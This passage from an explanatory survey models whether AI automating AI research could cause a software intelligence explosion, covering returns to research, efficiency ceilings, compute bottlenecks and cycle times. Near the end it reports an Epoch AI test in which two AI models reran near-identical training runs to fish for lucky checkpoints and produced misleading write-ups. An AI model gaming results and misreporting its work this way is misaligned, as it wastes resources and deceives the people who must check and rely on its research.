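*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor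 of two, the factor by which the workforce grows, and slows if it grows by more.

The exponent, p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r), depends on λ as well as r. With r = 2, the exponent is 1.5 if λ is 1 and 1.15 if λ is 0.3.

The letter r also stands for different things in different papers. Some papers count doublings of training efficiency, each of which halves the compute needed to train a system to a given level. Others count any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers, which gives a higher r. Some credit all past progress to researchers, while others credit part of it to growth in compute. In Burtsev's model, r is the baseline speed of research and has no threshold at 1.

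### Harder ideas and a finite store of ideas

If ideas get steadily harder to find, the exponent falls and blowup may not occur, but software efficiency, A, still grows without limit. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, A eventually grows as time to the power 2.33, so a tenfold increase in elapsed time multiplies it by about 215.

A finite supply of possible discoveries limits how far software can improve, just as the supply of fuel limits a thermal explosion. Once researchers have found every improvement that a given amount of hardware allows, adding more researchers can't improve the software further.

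The table shows both effects. In each row, A starts at 1, growing at an instantaneous rate of 100% a year. The last two columns add a ceiling at 1,000 by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/1000). The values of r assume λ = 1.

| Exponent p | r | Blowup date, no ceiling | 1,000-fold gain, no ceiling | 500-fold gain, with ceiling | Rise from 100 to 500, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | None | 10.0 years | 9.8 years | 3.8 years |
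| 1.0 | 1.00 | None | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | Year 10 | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | Year 2 | 1.94 years | 1.96 years | 53 days |

With the ceiling, the last two rows no longer reach infinity, but their growth still differs greatly. With an exponent of 1.1, the growth rate peaks at 143% a year, and most observers would call the path exponential. With an exponent of 1.5, it peaks at about 1,200% a year. An r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a dramatic acceleration, and a large gain is still possible when r is a little below 1.

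The initial speed also matters. Forethought considers AI that has just taken over all AI research and doubles software efficiency in the first month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold within a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the idealised equation blows up after about twelve weeks.

### Estimates of r

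Researchers estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, introduced new statistical methods and estimates. The table lists Epoch's central figures for five fields, as Forethought's March 2025 paper reports them, and two rougher figures from the Forethought paper.

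| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 (computing power per dollar) | About 5 |

The figure for algorithms in general is a simple ratio. On problems with large datasets, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4. Few of those programmers and graduates were trying to improve algorithms, so 7% could be far from the actual growth in research effort. Forethought itself advises taking the estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

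The image-recognition estimate rests on the best data. Training efficiency there doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so an r of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled about every thirteen months. But the 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values at which blowup is impossible.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) starts with this figure of 1.4 and adjusts it for AI that does its own research on fixed compute.

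| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Remove the growth of compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the chance to explore ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Allow for worsening returns by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

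Gains in training efficiency count roughly double because a company can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, which contributes more to research than an extra copy of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

The reduction for hardware scale comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Part of the faster rate may have come from algorithms that work only on larger computers than anyone had used before, and researchers with fixed compute would lose that source of easy discoveries.

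The final figure of 1.2 is close enough to 1, the threshold for acceleration, that removing a single adjustment can move it below. Leaving out the factor for capability would lower it to about 0.6, and leaving out the improvements after training would lower it to about 0.8. Leaving out the reduction for hardware scale would raise it to about 2.1. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates at first. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it rests mostly on judgement applied to one dataset.

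### Criticisms of the estimates

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. Researchers often measure effort by counting published papers in a field, which misses ideas from other fields. Counting only the staff and compute of leading AI companies leaves out university research that the companies used. It isn't obvious which way these errors bias estimates of r. If the uncounted work grew faster than the counted work, total effort grew faster than measured and the estimate is too high, while slower growth in the uncounted work would make it too low. Ho and Whitfill think that deliberate experiments would settle more than further analysis of the same historical data.

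The growth of compute almost certainly makes estimates of r too high. Researchers had more and more compute for testing ideas, but the simplest estimates attribute all the progress to the researchers. If researchers and compute mattered equally, and compute grew twice as fast as the number of researchers, then only a third of the progress came from adding researchers, and an r of 1.4 falls to about 0.47.

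Forethought accepts the objection but makes a much smaller correction, from 4 to 3. It argues that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those training runs grew along with the supply of compute, so researchers could not run more such experiments than before. Better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and improvements such as prompting need little compute to test. The reply is strongest if small experiments predict the results of large ones. As an example, Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

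The size of the correction depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Forethought's August model makes a middle assumption, setting the elasticity of substitution between them at 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this assumption on data from four AI companies.

Evidence from outside AI is mixed. Values of r well above 1 are not unusual for computing hardware, but Forethought notes in its August paper that returns fall more steeply in most fields than in software research. If AI software comes to resemble those fields as it matures, r will fall.

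### How far software efficiency could rise

Software efficiency has some maximum, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Forethought's August paper estimates in two stages how far this maximum is above the efficiency of the first fully automated AI researchers.

The first stage compares how efficiently AI and people learn. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, that AI learns about ten thousand times less efficiently than a person. Forethought allows for a gap of anywhere from a hundred to a million times.

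In the second stage, Forethought estimates how far human learning falls short of the best possible by listing seven sources of improvement and guessing a range for each.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
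| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends gives roughly 10⁴, and multiplying the high ends gives roughly 10¹⁴. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and people brings the total improvement to between 10⁶-fold and 10¹⁶-fold. Recent AI progress has been equivalent to increasing training compute about tenfold each year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

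These are guesses multiplied together, and the product depends on how independent the guesses are. The range also extends far beyond past experience. Forethought cites a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2, but cites no example of a much larger gain. It also cites the sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

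*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has also drawn the opposite criticism, that its model's range for the ceiling is too narrow. In an online discussion, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

The argument that the ceiling is well above human level is stronger than the argument for any particular estimate of it. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to expect the first to be close to the best possible. People also differ widely in ability, which would be odd if the human brain were near a limit.

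### How early a ceiling takes effect

Forethought combined these ranges in a simulation. It begins when AI takes over AI research in full, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. From then on, r determines whether progress accelerates or slows. Across thousands of random draws from the ranges, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year in about 60% of cases, and at least ten years of progress in about 20%. A version that includes the time needed to retrain AI systems gives almost the same figures.

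In this model, the ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it, because each doubling of efficiency lowers r by the same amount, until r is zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling. If the ceiling is at the median distance of eleven years of progress, r drops below 1 once training efficiency has risen about 70-fold.

With all parameters at their medians, the pace of progress climbs only about 30% above its level just after automation and then declines. The first year brings about four years' worth of progress. Nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from runaway acceleration.

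In a thermal explosion, by contrast, the limiting effect of fuel is proportional to the share already burned. If the software ceiling worked the same way, r would stay at 1.2 until efficiency was close to the maximum, and the same starting speed and ceiling would bring all eleven years of progress in about ten months.

The two versions agree on whether growth must end and how far it can go, but the path growth takes before then depends on how gradually good ideas run out, and there is almost no evidence about that. Forethought acknowledges that its assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction": returns might fall sharply while software is still far from the limit, or hold up until it is within a factor of ten of the limit.

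### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev treats the same competition as a question of stability. The model measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Leaving out the delay in the feedback, its equation is

x' = s f(x) e^(Φ(x)).

Here x is capability and s is the baseline speed of research. The factor f falls as ideas get harder to find, and Φ rises as AI contributes more. The reproduction number R, which must exceed 1 for small gains to amplify themselves, compares the two:

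R = (rate at which Φ rises with x) / (rate at which −ln f rises with x).

For the standard equation, setting x = ln A gives ln x' = constant + λx − βx. The numerator of R is then λ and the denominator is β, so R equals r. Burtsev's version is more general because both rates can change as AI advances. It also multiplies the feedback by the share of potential gains that survives testing, integration and deployment in the next system. If half are lost, an R of 1.2 becomes 0.6, even though the AI is as capable as before.

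Burtsev represents a finite set of discoveries by letting f fall to zero at a frontier X, so research gets harder without limit as x approaches X. The feedback stays bounded, so R must drop below 1 before x reaches X, and any self-amplification is therefore temporary.

Burtsev simulated this on a scale where today's capability is 0, broad human-level competence (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is 0.5, far greater ability (artificial superintelligence, or ASI) is 0.8, and the frontier is 1. The rows of the table differ only in the strength of the feedback.

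| Strength of feedback | Highest R | Capability at which R falls below 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | – | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a feedback strength of 3, self-amplification is weak and ends well before AGI. The later step from AGI to ASI still takes 12 years instead of 72, because AI's earlier gains remain after R falls below 1 and AI continues to help with research. With a strength of 15 and the same frontier, the step takes less than six months.

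The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev set the no-feedback case so that AGI arrives in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour. These strengths have not been measured directly.

A frontier of this kind applies to one way of building AI. A new architecture or training method could move X outward and raise R again. Self-amplification could then come in several bursts, like the temperature surges in a continuously fed reactor.

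### Feedback between fields

Software research also feeds other fields and draws on them. Suppose AI systems do the research on both software and chips, and their number is proportional to A × H, where H is the computing power that a fixed budget buys. Each field has its own r. For both to grow at steady rates g_A and g_H, the rates must satisfy

g_A = r_A(g_A + g_H) and g_H = r_H(g_A + g_H).

Adding the equations shows that this requires r_A + r_H = 1. If the sum is larger, growth accelerates and the equations blow up. For example, if r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, growth from either alone would fade, but together they exceed the threshold with a sum of 1.2.

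Davidson and colleagues extend this idea to a network of research sectors. Their model is semi-endogenous, meaning that growth comes from new ideas, which get harder to find, so lasting growth normally needs ever more research effort. Automation adds two feedback loops. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

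This explains how the 5% automation in other sectors can matter in their six-year simulation. Those sectors only have to add enough to the feedback from software for the two together to sustain an explosion. The six years depend on the calibration to recent AI trends, and a simulation that reaches infinity has no effective ceiling on ideas. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the loops can reinforce each other than of how far growth would go.

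Burtsev finds the same effect between organisations. In one scenario, three developers each have R below 1, but improvements spread between them so readily that the group as a whole amplifies its gains. The group goes from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while three closed laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, even though the open group puts in 20% less research effort. An estimate of r for one company or field can therefore be below 1 while the wider system is above 1.

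The network result also depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. If it advances slowly, the tasks that AI cannot yet do may slow progress everywhere else.

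## Scarce inputs: compute for experiments and tasks AI cannot yet do

The standard equation for AI software research makes research effort proportional to the number of AI researchers. But those researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and people still do part of the work. If compute or human labor stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, it can hold research back even when good ideas are plentiful.

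### How a fixed input limits research effort

Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Let L be the amount of research labour, human and AI together, and let K be the compute available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu combine them into research effort R as follows:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The constant σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Near σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The constant γ is the weight of compute. If K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.1, 1% more compute initially raises effort by 0.1%, while 1% more labour raises it by 0.9%.

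When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research effort then approaches an upper limit of γ^(−σ/(1−σ))K. The table shows how much effort rises as labour grows, with compute fixed at 1 and γ = 0.1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 46 | 219 | 10,000 |
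| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | None |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 816 | None |

An elasticity (σ) below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but that ceiling is 10 at σ = 0.5 and a billion at σ = 0.9. A tenfold rise in labour gives similar results at σ = 0.8, where there is a ceiling, and at σ = 2, where there is none.

Now let AI researchers supply all the labour, so that L grows in proportion to software efficiency A. Take r = 2 and λ = 1, with A starting at 1 and growing at 100% a year. If compute for experiments doesn't matter, A blows up in year 2. With σ = 0.5 and the same γ, the growth rate is

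A'/A = √A / (0.9 + 0.1A).

The growth rate of software efficiency, A, peaks at 167% a year when A reaches 9 and falls back to 100% by the time A reaches 81. Software efficiency takes 1.7 years to rise tenfold, 3.4 years to rise 100-fold and 7.9 years to rise 1,000-fold. Without the limit, these gains take 1.4, 1.8 and 1.9 years. With σ = 0.8, the growth rate keeps rising until A has increased about 6,600-fold.

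The condition for blowup also depends on σ. If σ > 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ = 1, it is r > 1/(1 − γ), so r must exceed 2 when compute has a weight of γ = 1/2. If σ < 1, blowup requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Evidence from four AI companies

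Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the formula above, if a company minimises its costs, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises its compute per worker by σ%. They fitted this relationship to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two looked like good substitutes. Replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models (research compute divided by training compute) lowered the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without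 more large experiments.

The two estimates diverge because the price of compute fell while the largest models grew. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but training a leading model takes 100 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. In the companies' data, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than wages, which suggests that they could not easily do without full-scale experiments. If raw compute is what matters, the growing share went on something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute was replacing labour.

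The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, so only staff numbers vary in the second version. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 figure of 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but the gap shows that outsiders don't know this number well. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

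The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is just below the threshold of 1, but in the numerical example the ceiling on research effort would still be more than 100 million times the starting level.

A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives a rough idea of the weight of compute. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If those losses would slow research equally and σ is 1, compute has a weight of about 0.59, and blowup on fixed compute requires r to exceed 2.4. The question was hypothetical,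 and the calculation assumes the answers hold for much larger changes.

### Small experiments and large models

AI researchers might work around a shortage of compute by selecting ideas more carefully, or by learning from small models what would happen in large ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a multiplier. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments.

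A constant multiplier, however large, only raises the ceiling on research effort. Removing the ceiling requires a multiplier that keeps growing as AI improves. If the multiplier doubled every time software efficiency doubled, the supply of useful experiments would keep pace with the AI workforce, and the condition for blowup would again be r > 1. The argument for substitution therefore holds only if AI systems keep increasing their advantage over people at extrapolating from small tests.

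More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for each experiment, as Forethought argues. Whitfill and Wu reply that it reduces the compute needed to train leading models by the same proportion. If a company uses the freed compute to train a more capable model, each full-scale experiment must then test that more compute-intensive model, so the company can run only as many as before. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

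Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether past innovations were equally valuable at every scale. An earlier study estimated that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other known innovations add less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

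Much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. In experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM network to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. When the results were extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million adjustable parameters.

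The results partly support the hope that researchers can learn from small experiments. Tests on small models of several sizes were enough to show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But small experiments helped mislead researchers about how to balance model size and data. An influential 2020 analysis recommended using too little data as models grew, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models it studied. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, assuming developers had been following the earlier advice.

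Their findings could also lower Forethought's estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the rate of progress as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models, or one doubling every 20 months and every 9 months. Forethought multiplied r by 9/16 to allow for hardware scale, using a similar pair of figures from image recognition, which lowered it from 3 to 1.7. The language-model figures give a factor of about 0.44, which would lower it to 1.3. After Forethought's further deduction of 0.5 for worsening returns, the final estimate would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2. That reduction may be too large for a company that already owns big data centres, since it could still use every discovery that pays off at their present size.

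### Tasks that only people can do

The standard equation also treats all research labour as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

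Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and combines them with the same kind of production function, where σ now measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. He assumes that it is below 1. AI can do a share a of the tasks, and people must do the rest. However cheap AI labour becomes, it can multiply the research effort of the human staff by no more than

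(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Tadepalli takes his central assumption of σ = 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation. Even at σ = 0, automation helps because people can move from the automated tasks to the others. If AI could never do the last 1% of tasks, research effort would have a ceiling, but that ceiling could be 100 times the effort of people alone at σ = 0, or 130,000 times at σ = 0.61.

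In Tadepalli's model, the share a never reaches 100%, but an explosion is still possible if both a and efficiency (AI labour per unit of compute) rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit research, and if only a rises, a company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as returns that must each exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. The lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

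| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli combined estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance is falling. One estimate uses the falling price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions. He then divided the combined growth rate by the growth of research staff, which has more than doubled each year at leading laboratories.

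Tadepalli measured capability by the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he inferred that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The calculation assumes that the pattern in these tasks continues to much longer ones. He attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute.

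In Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which drew each input at random from a plausible range, 49% met both conditions. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations. The speed of efficiency progress also affects the outcome most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth exploded, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

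In this model, compute is used only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments and for training, and says the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. Including compute for experiments could easily push efficiency returns below 1. Suppose it mattered as much as staff, with σ = 1 between them, and grew 3.3-fold a year, the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips as a whole. Staff growth would then explain only about 42% of past progress, and the return to adding researchers on fixed compute would fall from 1.07 to about 0.45.

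The model also represents AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency on tasks that AI already does. Such judgement could reduce how many experiments researchers need, so this simplification may make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### Uneven automation in practice

Records from inside an AI company show how much the usefulness of AI varies between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives these figures:

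| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their output to users.

If a project's human working hours are split equally between coding and monitoring, and each AI success removes the need for human work while each failure leaves all of it, people still have to do 48% of the original hours. The project goes about twice as fast as it would without AI. Perfect agents for monitoring would raise that to only 2.7 times as fast, because people would still have to do three-quarters of the coding.

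OpenAI's figures also suggest that Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns may be too high. Between March and October, the share of tasks that needed human help fell from 77% to 54% for the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% for the longer ones. If these tasks were typical of all research, and Tadepalli's other central values held, capability returns would be about 0.7 to 0.8 instead of 3.45. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they delegated harder work as the agents improved, automation progressed faster than these percentages imply.

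The same unevenness can arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, whose compute requirements add together. If each part uses half the compute and AI can improve only one, cutting that part's compute to zero would only halve the total. They expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its speed.

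Success at separate tasks doesn't show that AI can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether it can. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

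Sol's method achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's slower training, and it seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

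This behaviour is the opposite of better experimental design, because the models used scarce compute on runs that taught them nothing. Their write-ups were also misleading, so people had to check every result. If AI systems produce research faster than people can check it, checking becomes one of the tasks that slow the rest.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the paper's results even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. However, they tested only one technique, and they report that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

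### Compute time as a limited flow

A fixed supply of compute limits the rate of research but not the total number of discoveries, because experiments use up machine time and leave the machines intact. Fixed compute therefore acts less like depletion than like the inflow to a stirred reactor, which limits the rate of production. In the numerical example with σ = 0.5, research effort levels off at ten times its starting value, but software efficiency keeps growing, eventually as the square of time, and would stop growing only if ideas ran out.

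The limit on compute is stricter in one way, because nobody can save unused chip hours for later experiments, whereas the first surge in a reactor can draw on a full tank. The nearest equivalent to a full tank is compute that a company is using for something else, and each way of reassigning it raises the limit only once. If OpenAI already used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, moving the rest to experiments would have added only 11%. A company could also use the machines that serve customers, but it would lose revenue. As better software lets fewer machines run the same AI researchers, it could reassign the machines this frees. If it started with an even split between researchers and experiments, this could at most double the compute for experiments.

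Human working time is also a flow, but AI progress can weaken that limit directly as AI takes over more tasks. AI progress weakens the limit on experiments only if researchers learn more from each hour of compute or the company gets more machines. More machines would let the company run more experiments in parallel, but a long training run would still have to finish before anyone could learn from the result.

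## The time it takes to build and test a successor

In the standard equation for AI research, an improvement speeds up further research immediately. In practice, a company has to write the code, train the next model and test it before the improvement can speed up research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that this delay, the generation time of the feedback loop, determines whether blowup is possible.

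### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

Number the trips around the loop 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Tₙ be the time that trip n takes and Gₙ the amount it adds to AI capability, A. Ord's theorem is that A blows up exactly when two conditions both hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. If the cycle times add up to a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles fit into the time T₁ + T₂ + …, and A passes every finite level before that time is up.

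Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, trip n takes a time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. The trip times shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so there is no blowup. In the second, trip n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop blows up because the trip times have a finite sum, while the additions to A have an infinite one.

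The theorem can't be used to predict which loop grows more in any period of practical interest. If A starts at 1, the first loop takes it past 10⁶⁰⁰ in four trips, by t = 2.08. In the second loop, A reaches infinity at about t = 100.6, but it has risen by only about 460 when 99% of that time has passed.

A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee blowup either. Suppose A starts at 2, and each cycle takes a month and squares it. A doubles once in the first month, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its doubling time halves every month and approaches zero. But A is still finite after any number of months, because it has been through only that many cycles. Blowup would require the times of all the doublings to add up to a finite total, as they do in Solomonoff's example. Here the total is infinite, because each month's doublings together take a month.

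### Solomonoff's example with a shortest cycle

In that example the doublings take 24 months, 12 months, 6 months and so on. The times add up to 48 months and the gains have no limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

This schedule is a later simplification. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts with computing costs that halve every four years. In its equations, spending on computers enlarges a community of human and artificial computer scientists, and a larger community makes costs fall faster. If one year's spending at the initial prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, the combined community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he called the continued exponential fall in computing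 costs the critical assumption. The equations also have no generation time, since cheaper computers enlarge the community immediately.

If no cycle in the 24-12-6 schedule can take less than a month, the first five doublings are unaffected and finish at month 46.5. The sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later doubling also takes a month. By month 48, A has doubled six times, a 64-fold rise, and from then on it grows 4,096-fold a year. The table shows the effect of other minimum cycle times.

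| Shortest possible cycle | Rise by month 48 | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 256-fold | 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold |
| None | Infinite | – |

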